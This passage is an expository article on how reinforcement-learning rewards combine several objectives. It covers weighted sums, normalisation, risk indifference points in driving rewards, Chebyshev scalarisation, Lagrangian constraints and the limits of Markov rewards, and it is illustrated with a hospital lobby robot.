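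That reward is a plain sum with no explicit weights. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the driving papers it reviewed combine their terms this way, and criticizes this for giving safety the same weight as progress. The roundabout reward suggests that the problem can be worse. Without explicit weights, a term's importance depends on the size of the numbers the designers chose and how often they occur, so a plain sum does not make the terms equally important.

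### Putting the measures on one scale

Designers often try to remove units by *normalising* the measures, or rescaling each one to a common range. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) scales each aim in a simulated car's reward to between 0 and 1 so that the weights are easier to choose and compare. It sorts the aims into levels, each with a quarter of the weight of the one above. Progress has a weight of 1, driving style (keeping to the target speed and the middle of the lane) has 0.25, and comfort has 0.0625. In a single step, the roughest possible ride therefore reduces the reward by a sixteenth of the amount that top speed adds.

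Normalising makes such weights easier to interpret, but it also affects how many users served offset one discomfort event. Suppose the lobby engineers divide users served by 40 and discomfort events by 18, the highest values in the table, and weight the results equally. Each event then counts for 1/18 and each visitor for 1/40, which is the same as setting w to 40/18, or about 2.2, and Cautious scores highest. Adding a Reckless policy, which serves 41 visitors and causes 60 discomfort events, changes the result even though nobody would choose that policy. The highest discomfort value is now 60, so equal weights correspond to w = 41/60, or about 0.7, and Brisk scores highest.

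The exchange rate can also drift during training. Some software divides a reward by its recent standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. If the designers apply this to each term separately, events gain weight as they become rarer. When the robot upsets someone in 1% of steps, the standard deviation of the event count is about 0.1. Once training reduces this to 0.01% of steps, the standard deviation is about 0.01, and each event counts ten times as much. Dividing the whole sum by a single number avoids this because it leaves the ratio between the terms unchanged.

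Money is a common scale that does not depend on which policies are being compared. Pathare and colleagues used it in their truck study, and Knox and colleagues propose it for driving in general. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing other outcomes by what people would pay for them, and note that government agencies already price small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. In the lobby, a manager who values each visitor helped at $4 and would pay $10 to prevent a discomfort event has chosen w = 2.5. The manager still has to decide what preventing the event is worth, and the visitors might give a different figure.

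### One penalty at two settings

In *EmoBipedNav*, Zhu, Raju and colleagues (2025) report the effect of changing a single reward weight for Digit, a simulated two-legged robot they trained to walk 8 metres among pedestrians and obstacles. The robot gains 0.5 for reaching the goal and 0.3 for each metre it gets closer. It loses 0.6 for a collision and 0.1 for each 0.4-second walking step it spends in somebody's discomfort zone. The zone extends 0.2 metres from a person who looks happy, 0.35 from one who looks neutral and 0.5 from one who looks angry, sad, fearful or surprised.

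When Zhu and colleagues raised the discomfort penalty from 0.1 to 0.6, the robot entered discomfort zones less often, but its trips took longer because it moved more cautiously. They give no figures for either change, so readers cannot tell how much time the robot lost for each intrusion it avoided. One step in a discomfort zone cancels the reward for a third of a metre of progress at the lower setting and two metres at the higher one, where the penalty equals that for a collision. They tuned the reward by hand and describe the result as feasible but not optimal.

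The reward for progress helps to explain the longer trips. If d₀ is the robot's distance from the goal at the start and dₙ its distance after n steps, the payments for progress add up to

0.3 (d₀ − d₁) + 0.3 (d₁ − d₂) + … + 0.3 (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = 0.3 (d₀ − dₙ)

The intermediate distances cancel out, so the robot earns no extra reward by walking in circles, and a detour reduces its reward only slightly, through discounting. A robot that loses little reward by arriving late will therefore take a long detour to avoid a penalty of 0.6.

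The effective weight on discomfort also depends on how the penalty is counted. The robot loses 0.1 at most once per step, however many people's zones it has entered. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule to keep the robot from becoming too cautious, but as a result the robot loses no more for squeezing through a group of five than for passing too close to one person. In the lobby, a similar rule would make each visitor's discomfort count for less in a crowd.

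Engineers can sometimes reduce discomfort without changing the weight. In a separate comparison with the emotions switched off, a robot that learned from raw laser scans spent 766 steps in discomfort zones over 500 trials and took 27.2 seconds on average. A robot that learned from maps built from the scans, with more detail close by, spent 226 steps there and took 28.8 seconds. Both counts include steps near obstacles, so they don't measure only people's discomfort. A weight only selects among the behaviours a robot can learn, and better sensing can add better ones.

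### How much risk a reward accepts

Weights on rare, serious events are hard to judge by looking at them. Few people could say whether −0.25 is a harsh or a lenient penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues translate such numbers into a risk that people can assess. They compare a certain outcome B with a gamble that ends either in a better outcome C or in a worse outcome A. The *indifference point* is the probability p of the better outcome at which the reward rates the gamble and the safe alternative as equally good:

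G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A)

where G is the return of each outcome. Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

This applies to the common crowd-navigation reward. Let A be a collision, with a return of −0.25, B standing still, with a return of 0, and C reaching the goal, with a return of 1. Then p = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so moving has a higher expected return than standing still if more than one trip in five succeeds, even if all the others end in a collision. This is our own calculation, and it ignores discounting and the penalties for coming close to people. With discounting at the study's factor of 0.99, a goal 50 steps away and collisions halfway there, the indifference point rises to about 24%.

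The crowd-navigation study ranks safety first when it evaluates robots, but its initial reward gives a robot very little incentive to stop for safety. In a dense crowd, a robot trained on that reward ran out of time in only 0.1% of runs and hit someone in 12.9%. The simulated pedestrians could not see the robot, so it would probably hit fewer people in a real crowd. The researchers then kept the collision penalty unchanged and added a penalty for abrupt changes in the curvature of the robot's path. Collisions fell to 9.8%, but the discomfort rate rose from 7.6% to 9.0%.

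Designers can also use the formula in reverse to choose a penalty from the risk they will accept. If reaching the goal is worth 1, standing still is worth 0, and the robot should move only when its chance of success is at least p, the penalty for a collision must be p/(1 − p). For a threshold of 99.9%, the penalty is 999, about four thousand times the one in the common reward.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

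Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail and wrote to their authors for details the papers left out. They applied eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first five has a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

| What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
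|---|---|
| Rewards for a style of driving instead of a result | Clear cases in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preferences that nearly everyone would reject | 7 of 9 rewards prefer a crash to staying parked |
| An indifference point that accepts too much risk | 9 of 9 accept more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Loopholes that a learning system can exploit | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| Missing measures | At least one missing in 10 of 10 |
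| Measures that count the same thing twice | No count given |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The first check is for *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards that guide a system towards good behaviour so that it learns faster. For example, designers might penalise lane changes because good drivers seldom make unnecessary ones, but the same penalty discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee. Shaping also caused the subtle loophole, in which a reward for staying near the middle of the track kept cars in a racing game from taking the fastest line.

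For the second check, Knox and colleagues calculated the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that never leaves its parking space. They could not do this for one of the ten rewards because its task had no collisions. Under the roundabout reward described above, the car that crashes earns 601.5 points and the parked car earns −50. A complete trip earns 1,225, so the car that crashes loses little more than the points for the second half of its trip. It also scored higher than the parked car under six other rewards.

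The two rewards that passed this check still allowed a great deal of risk. One, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision, and subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues put the returns at 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. The indifference point is therefore 9.1/10.9, or 83%, which allows about one crash for every five successful crossings. The crossing is only 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 110 metres. The time penalty lowers the indifference point, which would have been 93% if waiting had returned 0.

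Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about once per kilometre would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (Their 2021 preprint gave 4,666. The published appendix lists the return for a crash under this reward as −515.71, which omits the effect of speed; the correct value, about −2,342, gives the published result.) The human crash rates include only collisions reported to the police, whereas a simulator can register every bump, but that could hardly account for a factor of 2,000. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unfair to include the racing game in this comparison. The other eight rewards were for driving on ordinary roads, although their designers trained the cars largely in simulators.

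All eight research teams that described their process had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the measures until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting weights may suit only the situations and training time in which the designers tried them, and that their effect elsewhere is unknown. If the designers then compare several learning algorithms, the comparison also favours the one they used while tuning. Knox and colleagues consider it reasonable to adjust the reward when the designers learn something new about what they want by observing the robot's behaviour.

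Well-chosen weights cannot fix a badly constructed measure. Suppose a taxi company rewards each car for the share of the route it completes. A car that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average reward as a car that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would much prefer the second service, but changing the weight on progress cannot favor it, because both cars have the same average progress.

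### Heavy penalties and slow learning

One practical reason to keep collision penalties lenient is that a robot crashes often at the start of training. If the penalty is very large, staying still may score higher than moving, and a robot that learns to stay still stops gathering the experience it needs to improve. A collision penalty of 999 could leave the lobby robot parked for the whole of its training.

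Knox and colleagues reply that designers can often avoid this by starting from a reasonably good policy or by using shaping with proper guarantees. They add that no single lenient penalty would work throughout training, because a penalty mild enough for an untrained robot becomes too mild as the robot improves, so designers would have to keep raising it. The real reward describes the task and should not depend on the robot's skill. They therefore suggest fixing the real penalty from the start, then training with a much smaller penalty and raising that one in stages to the real value.

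They did not test this schedule and left a demonstration to future work. Nishimura and Yonetani tried a related approach, making the crowd denser during training instead of the penalty heavier. Their robot that could only steer around people reached its goal in 4% of runs when it trained among 20 pedestrians from the start, and in 70% when it trained among 10 pedestrians for 10,000 episodes and then among 20 for another 10,000. This supports starting gently but does not show that a robot would keep moving under a penalty of 999.

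### When waiting costs more than a crash

Designers often penalize delay so that a robot won't simply stay still, but this can go wrong too. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait, but if the car is penalized for every moment of delay, the total can exceed the penalty for a collision, and driving into the obstacle then scores better than waiting. They credit the example to Knox and colleagues and present it as an illustration, not an experimental result.

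Published rewards contain such numbers. The roundabout reward subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, which ends the run. Without discounting, a car that expects to be stuck for much more than ten seconds gets a higher total reward by crashing. Under the intersection reward, the penalty for waiting would take 200 seconds to match the penalty for a collision, and each run without hidden traffic ends after 20 seconds. That time limit prevents this fault in training, but a real obstacle can block the car for longer.

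Abouelazm and colleagues removed the penalty for running out of time from their own reward, so that the car could wait for others to pass. They added a risk term that penalises the car for getting too close to other vehicles or obstacles, so that it receives a warning before it hits anything. The required distance depends on speed and braking ability. They also made the collision penalty rise with speed, from 25 points at a standstill to 50 at top speed.

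A stationary car still loses 0.125 points per step, however, because the driving-style term penalises any difference from the target speed. By our calculation, without discounting, the car loses as many points by waiting for 200 steps as it does in the mildest collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, the speed penalty for waiting would never total more than 12.5 points. Whether this car can score better by crashing than by waiting therefore depends partly on the discount factor, which designers usually choose to make learning easier.

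To test the risk term, the researchers trained cars with and without it and sent them through simulated intersections without traffic lights. With the risk term, the collision rate fell from 35.5% to 19.6% in light traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest traffic. But the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3% in light traffic and from zero to 12.8% in the heaviest. Neither version of the reward penalized running out of time, so the experiment does not show the effect of removing that penalty.

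## Trade-offs that weights cannot select

Moderate never came first in the table of scores at four weights, even though no other policy dominates it. Trying more weights would not help. Moderate beats Cautious only if

26 − 10w > 20 − 2w, which requires w < 0.75

and it beats Brisk only if

26 − 10w > 40 − 18w, which requires w > 1.75.

No number meets both conditions, so Moderate loses to some other policy at every weight.

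A manager could still reasonably want Moderate. Cautious leaves many lost visitors without help, and 18 upset people an hour may be more than the hospital will accept. With only four policies, the manager can choose Moderate directly. But if the robot learns its policy by training on a weighted sum, training tends to lead away from policies like Moderate, and the manager may never find out that such a policy was possible.

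### Why the sum passes over Moderate

Picture a chart with discomfort events along the bottom and users served up the side. A straight line from Cautious to Brisk has its midpoint at 10 events and 30 users. Moderate also causes 10 events but serves only 26 users, so it lies 4 users below the line. A weighted sum gives the midpoint the average of the scores at the two ends, so at every weight

score of Moderate = ½ (score of Cautious + score of Brisk) − 4

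At least one of Cautious and Brisk must score at or above their average, so it beats Moderate by 4 points or more. Mathematicians call a front with a dent like this *non-convex*. A string pulled tight over the points from above would touch Idle, Cautious and Brisk, the only policies that a weighted sum can select.

Even a policy above the line can be hard to find. If Moderate served 31 users instead of 26, it would win, but only for weights between 1.125 and 1.375, so engineers who tried 1 and then 1.5 would miss it. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies this problem on fronts without dents, where the same change in weight can move the selected result far along the front or hardly at all. Its method estimates how far the result has moved at each weight, then chooses weights that space the results evenly. The method relies on the problem having an equivalent form in which each objective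 is strongly convex, or curved like a bowl, which ensures that each Pareto-optimal result has a weight that selects it. The choice among the four lobby policies does not meet that condition.

### Minimising the largest shortfall

The *Chebyshev rule*, a different way of scoring policies, does select Moderate. The engineers start from an ideal result that no policy achieves, here 40 users served and no discomfort. For each policy, they work out how far it falls short on each objective and keep only the larger shortfall. They then choose the policy for which that shortfall is smallest.

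| Policy | Users short of 40 | Events above 0 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Cautious | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Moderate | 14 | 10 | **14** |
| Brisk | 0 | 18 | 18 |

In the table, one event counts as much as one unserved visitor. The engineers can change that with a weight w, so that the rule minimises the larger of (40 − users) and (w × events). Every policy then has a range of weights that selects it: Brisk when w is below about 0.78, Moderate between 0.78 and 2, Cautious between 2 and 20, and Idle above 20.

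The weight no longer works as an exchange rate, however. While the shortfall in service is the larger one, extra discomfort costs nothing. A policy that served 26 users and caused 14 events would tie with Moderate, although Moderate dominates it. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid such ties with a smooth version of the rule. For two shortfalls a and b, it replaces the larger one with

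τ log(e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ))

where τ sets the amount of smoothing. This number stays close to the larger shortfall but rises a little whenever the smaller one does. With τ = 1, Moderate gets 14.02 and the policy with 14 events gets 14.69, so Moderate wins.

The result also depends on the ideal. If the engineers believed that a robot could serve 50 visitors an hour, Moderate's largest shortfall would be 24 and Brisk's would still be 18, so Brisk would win. In a large learning problem, nobody knows the best attainable value for each objective in advance, so Kubo and colleagues estimate it from data during training.

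### What learning algorithms found in practice

Selecting a policy from a list is easier than learning one. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much of a front each rule recovers when an algorithm must learn the policies. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future return from each action, and averaged their results over 10 trials.

Their first test was a small game called Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. More valuable treasures lie further away. The version they chose has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a non-convex front. They trained the submarine with 11 weight settings, using both weighted sums and the Chebyshev rule. The weighted sums produced two solutions, the nearest treasure and the furthest. The Chebyshev rule produced those and a third, which varied between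 runs.

They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which does not combine the objectives. It stores sets of non-dominated results for each action and learns many policies in one run. It found nine of the ten solutions and settled after about 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the other two methods.

*Hypervolume*, a common measure of success, would have hidden most of this difference. It is the size of the region of results that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. The two solutions from the weighted sums had 97% of the hypervolume of the full set of ten, so a team that checked only this number might think it had found nearly the whole front.

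In the second test, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shape on its way to a goal. Shah and Jeewa used 64 weight settings for the three objectives. This time the weighted sums did better, finding 12 solutions to the Chebyshev rule's 9 according to the results table, or 14 to 11 according to the discussion. The two rules found entirely different solutions, and since nobody knows the true front, it is unclear how many both missed. Pareto Q-learning could not run on Four-Room because it needs a table entry for every combination of situation and action, and there are too many.

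In both games, the weighted sums and the Chebyshev rule also lost solutions that they had found earlier in training. Shah and Jeewa suspect that each rule favours certain regions of the front. The Chebyshev rule probably also did poorly because the algorithm compares actions only by their future returns and ignores the rewards the agent has already received. This is harmless with a weighted sum, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. Under the Chebyshev rule, however, a lobby robot that has caused 12 discomfort events by half past nine should be more careful until ten than one that has caused none, but the algorithm treats both situations the same.

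### Tossing a coin between two policies

Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start of each hour and follows Cautious on heads and Brisk on tails. Over many hours, it averages 30 users served and 10 discomfort events. This is the midpoint of the line from Cautious to Brisk, and it dominates Moderate, which causes as many events but serves four fewer users. Moderate is Pareto-optimal only if the robot has to follow one of the four policies all the time.

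But half the hours in this average have 2 events and the other half have 18. A manager who must answer for each bad hour may well prefer Moderate, if its hours all stay close to 10.

The robot could instead toss the coin for each visitor. If one encounter has little effect on the next, most hours would then have about 10 events, and Moderate would lose that advantage too. However, visitors would see the robot wait for one person and drive straight up to the next, and the two counts might not capture how they feel about that.

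Randomising removes dents in any problem with finitely many situations and actions and a discounted return. Kubo and colleagues explain that the average results randomised policies can achieve in such a problem form a convex shape with flat sides and corners. A weighted sum still cannot single out a mixture on a flat side. At w = 1.25, Cautious, Brisk and every mixture of them score 17.5. At any other weight, a corner scores highest.

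The Chebyshev rule does select a mixture. If the robot follows Brisk in a share p of its hours and Cautious in the rest, the average hour falls 20 − 20p users short and has 2 + 16p events. Both equal 10 at p = ½, so the rule selects the coin toss. Raising w from 1 to 1.25 lowers the share of Brisk hours to 44% and changes the hourly averages from 30 users and 10 events to 28.75 users and 9 events.

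Kubo and colleagues prove that their smooth version behaves this way in general. Each setting of the weights has exactly one best result, every Pareto-optimal result is best for some setting, and small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the result as long as no weight gets too close to zero. To find the best result, their algorithm measures the current policy's averages and gives most weight to the objective with the larger weighted shortfall. It then improves the policy on that weighted sum, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy, and repeats. In the lobby, it would push a Cautious robot towards more service and a Brisk one towards less discomfort until the two shortfalls were about equal. The proofs cover problems small enough to list every situation. For larger problems, the researchers used neural networks without such guarantees, and got the best average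 hypervolume rank among recent methods on eight benchmark tasks.

### Judging the average, each hour or each step

The coin toss does well under the Chebyshev rule only because the rule was applied to the average hour. The manager could also calculate the largest shortfall for each hour and then average those numbers. The next table shows both calculations, assuming that every hour under a policy matches that policy's average.

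| Policy | Largest shortfall of the average hour | Average of each hour's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 14 | **14** |
| Brisk | 18 | 18 |
| Coin toss | **10** | 19 |

In an average hour, the coin toss falls short by 10 on both counts. But each actual hour is either a Cautious hour with a shortfall of 20 or a Brisk hour with a shortfall of 18. The coin toss therefore ranks first if the shortfall is calculated from the average hour (*scalarised expected returns*), but nearly last if it is calculated for each hour and then averaged (*expected scalarised returns*).

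Designers can also apply a non-linear rule to each step separately. In the lobby, they might count alarming five people at once as much worse than alarming five people one at a time. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues argue in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) that a single problem can involve all three timescales and that existing methods handle only one at a time. Their example is work with toxic substances, where a large dose can harm someone within a day and smaller doses add up over months or years.

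One study simulated a company in which an algorithm assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. More skilled workers receive a smaller dose from the same task. Each worker's utility follows an S-shaped curve that falls steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The researchers trained three algorithms, one each on utility for a single day, a single month and the average month, and a fourth on the product of the three utilities. The daily algorithm kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The monthly algorithm rotated the workers so that all three received about 400 a month, sometimes exceeding the daily limit. The average-month algorithm protected the two experienced workers at the expense of the least experienced one, and the combined algorithm did so even more.

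Mertens and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, with three training runs per method. The contrast between the two monthly schedules may not come from the timescale. We calculate from their formulas that a schedule that gives everyone a dose of 400 scores about 1.5 out of 3, whether one evaluates each month or the average month. Giving the most toxic task to the least experienced worker every day scores nearly 2 either way. The algorithm that evaluated each month therefore seems not to have found the best schedule for its own objective.

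The calculation also shows that an objective with an S-shaped curve favours further harm to a worker who is already far above the limit, because more exposure barely lowers the score. In the lobby, that worker would probably be the receptionist.

### Whether one reward can be enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward, a single number, can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. In their view, this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that no weights favour a solution in a concave part of the Pareto front, and that a single number cannot represent some preferences at all, such as a strict order of priority. Silver and colleagues also regard learning with several objectives as a special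 case that a general method would cover. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so the method for vectors is more general.

If the lobby manager judges each hour by its largest shortfall and averages the results, the manager's preferences meet the four classical conditions that Bowling and colleagues start from. In that case, a single reward that selects Moderate over the coin toss exists, but it must depend on the running totals of users and events.

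Bowling and colleagues give a small example of why such a reward needs memory. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1. If its designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should always choose the opposite of the number it received. It cannot learn to do so from a reward that depends only on the latest step, called a *Markov reward*, unless its description of the situation includes the first number.

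A manager who judges the average hour prefers a coin toss between Brisk and Cautious to either policy, because the toss has a shortfall of 10, compared with 18 for Brisk and 20 for Cautious. This preference breaks the independence condition, as does preferring a coin toss between Ann and Ben to picking one of them. No reward can express either preference, however much history it takes into account.

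A defender of single rewards can reply that this manager cares about totals over a longer period, such as the number of complaints in a month. If the engineers treat the whole month as one run, they can write a reward that depends on its running totals. The robot would then alternate between Cautious and Brisk hours to keep the totals balanced. This reply works if someone can say how long the period is and the robot can keep count for that long.

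### What a reward without memory cannot express

Most learning software uses Markov rewards, so their limits matter in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that when a rule ranks policies by their average results on several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also does. This is a learning-agent counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem. The proof assumes that the environment and discount factor stay the same and that the new reward must rank every policy correctly, including randomised ones.

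The last assumption is strong. If the engineers only want one particular policy to come out best, a Markov reward can always achieve that, as long as the policy does not randomise and depends only on the current situation. For example, they could reward the robot for every step in which it does what Moderate would do. But they would need to have Moderate already, and then they could just install it. Skalse and Abate ask for the whole ranking because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish better from worse among the rest.

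They also prove that a Markov reward cannot express the kind of risk aversion that comes from applying a curved function to the return. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. The theorem does not apply directly to the lobby hour, which ends and has no discounting, but a manager who minds later upsets more than earlier ones still needs a robot that counts them.

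Some instructions concern what the robot could do, whether or not it ever does it. The manager might want the robot to always be able to clear the corridor for an emergency trolley, even on days when no trolley comes. Skalse and Abate show that for any one building, engineers can write an ordinary reward for such a goal by working out which positions would trap the robot. But unless the goal is trivial, no single reward expresses it in every building. A hospital that moved the robot to another wing might have to write a new reward.

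Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, finds another limit when objectives have different discount factors. In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 in total, and playing forever is worth 1.00. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

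Pitis proves that this kind of problem is unavoidable when a method for combining objectives must meet four requirements. First, the individual and combined preferences must satisfy the classical conditions. Second, today's preferences about tomorrow must match the preferences held tomorrow. Third, as in Harsanyi's argument, the combined preferences must rank two options equally whenever every objective does. Fourth, the method must work for any set of objectives, and each objective must be able to affect the result.

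The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, slightly more than the 2.68 for another day of play followed by work, so the agent keeps to its plan. This requires storing one extra number per objective.

If the discount factors are equal, a fixed weighted sum satisfies all the requirements. The lobby robot doesn't have this problem because it adds up both counts without discounting. The problem would arise if the engineers discounted service and discomfort at different rates, perhaps because they thought a fright mattered mainly when it happened.

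In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study tasks that a designer describes directly, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They assume finitely many situations and actions, policies that do not randomise, and a reward that does not depend on earlier events. They prove that each kind of description includes some tasks that no such reward can express. They also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

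One of their counterexamples depends on choices that are acceptable only in certain combinations, which can easily happen in a lobby. Suppose the robot can greet visitors at the entrance, at the lifts, at both or at neither, and the manager wants it to greet everyone exactly once. Let y be the reward for greeting someone at the lifts. Then y must be negative for greeting only at the entrance to beat greeting at both places, but positive for greeting only at the lifts to beat not greeting at all. The engineers can resolve this contradiction by letting the robot remember whom it has greeted.

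Another of their counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in what the robot would do in a situation it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not accept this as a failure of rewards, because both policies lead to exactly the same events. For the same reason, the choice between them makes no difference to the lobby manager.

The engineers could also keep several rewards and set a minimum for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, if policies do not randomise, several Markov rewards together can pick out any chosen set of them. In the greeting example, one reward could give +1 per greeting, with a minimum average of 1 per visitor, and the other could give −1 per greeting, with a minimum average of −1. Among the four fixed policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both minimums. However, a robot that chooses at random could also meet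 them by greeting half the visitors twice and ignoring the rest.

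## Limits and priority orders in place of weights

A manager who cannot say how many served visitors offset one upset visitor may still know how many upsets the hospital will accept. Suppose the lobby manager asks for as many users served as possible, with at most ten discomfort events an hour. The engineers then look for the policy π that solves

maximise U(π) subject to D(π) ≤ 10

where U(π) is the average number of users served in an hour and D(π) the average number of discomfort events. The limit is a *constraint*, and the amount it allows is the *budget*. Researchers call a learning problem with such a budget a *constrained Markov decision process*.

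Idle, Cautious and Moderate stay within the budget, and Moderate serves the most people of the three. A limit can therefore select Moderate, which no weight could. The choice depends on whether the manager means ten events in an average hour or in every hour.

### Turning the limit into a price

Standard learning algorithms still need a single number to maximise. The usual solution puts a price λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier* after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, on each event above the budget:

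score = U − λ (D − 10)

The engineers train the robot at one price, count the events and adjust the price. They raise it if the robot exceeded the budget and lower it if the robot stayed below, though never to less than zero:

new λ = λ + η (D − 10)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Starting from a price of zero with η = 0.1, the four lobby policies give this sequence:

| Round | Price | Best policy at that price | Events per hour | Change in price |
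|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Brisk | 18 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Brisk | 18 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | Cautious | 2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Brisk | 18 | +0.8 |

From then on, the weight alternates between 0.8 and 1.6. With η = 0.01, it eventually alternates between 1.20 and 1.28, and a smaller η keeps it even closer to 1.25, where Brisk and Cautious tie. The robot spends half the rounds on each policy, so it averages 30 users and 10 events, the same as the coin toss between the two.

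No policy or mixture can do better within the budget. Suppose a policy's score is the number of users it serves, minus 1.25 for each event over the budget or plus 1.25 for each event under it. Brisk then scores 40 − 1.25 × 8 = 30, Cautious scores 20 + 1.25 × 8 = 30, Moderate scores 26 and Idle scores 12.5. No policy scores above 30, so no mixture does either. A policy or mixture that keeps to the budget has a score at least as high as the number of users it serves, so it can serve at most 30 users.

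A limit on the average is therefore a weight that the algorithm finds automatically, but it gives the manager finer control than a weight set by hand. The weight is 1.25 at any limit between 2 and 18 events, and only the mixture changes. With a limit of 6, the robot follows Cautious three-quarters of the time and Brisk the rest, and serves 25 users an hour. The manager can also use the weight to see how much the limit reduces service, because raising the limit from 10 events to 11 would let the robot serve 1.25 more users.

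Limits and weights also respond differently to crowds. When the lobby filled up and every policy caused four times as many events, a weight of 3 made the robot park. With a limit of 10 events, the robot would instead follow Cautious, which now causes 8, and add an occasional Brisk hour. The weight implied by the limit would fall to about 0.31 visitors per event. The manager would then, perhaps unintentionally, be treating each event as less serious in busy hours than in quiet ones.

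The swings in the table are a practical problem because engineers who stop training at an arbitrary moment may be left with Brisk, which is 8 events over the limit. Real software changes the policy and the penalty gradually, which makes the swings smaller, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) still lists oscillation among the method's known weaknesses.

### Bad hours and badly treated people

If the manager wants no hour to have more than ten events, the mixture does not qualify, because its Brisk hours have 18. If every hour matches its policy's average, the best remaining choice is Moderate, which serves 26 users.

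However, the number of discomfort events varies from hour to hour. If the events are independent, an hour under Moderate will have more than ten about 42% of the time. Even Cautious will exceed ten about once in 120,000 hours, so only a parked robot would be certain to stay within the limit. A workable rule must specify how often, or by how much, the robot may exceed it.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) mentions two such risk-sensitive limits from earlier research. A limit on the *value at risk* could require at most ten events in 95% of hours. A robot could meet it by following Brisk for about one hour in twenty and Cautious the rest of the time, since the limit doesn't depend on how bad the worst hours are. A limit on the *conditional value at risk* applies to the average of the worst 5% of hours. This robot would average about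 18 events in those hours, so a limit of ten would rule the schedule out.

Neither rule depends on who is uncomfortable. All ten permitted events could happen to the receptionist, who already experiences 8 of Brisk's 18 events. If the robot can tell people apart, the engineers could add a limit of one event an hour per person, with its own multiplier.

A limit also gives the robot no reason to cause fewer events than the limit allows. Suppose the engineers found a policy that served 25 visitors and caused only 3 events. Moderate would still rank first under the hourly limit, although it upsets seven more people to help one more visitor. The engineers could correct this by also subtracting a small penalty for each event within the limit, and a penalty of 0.2 visitors would be enough to change the choice. They would again have to pick a weight, but it would matter less because the limit still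 rules out the worst policies.

### Household robots trained under a limit

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the Lagrangian method to train a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot's movements. The model was trained in simulated homes on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and doing both in sequence. The robot incurred a cost of 1 each time it broke a safety rule, for example by colliding repeatedly in a corner, knocking over fragile things or touching a hot stove. These costs measure hazards and damage but not discomfort.

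The researchers trained a robot for success alone with an existing method, FLaRe, and set the budget at 20% of the safety cost that robot reached. They also trained a version of FLaRe that subtracted the safety costs from the reward as a fixed penalty. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average safety cost per run.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
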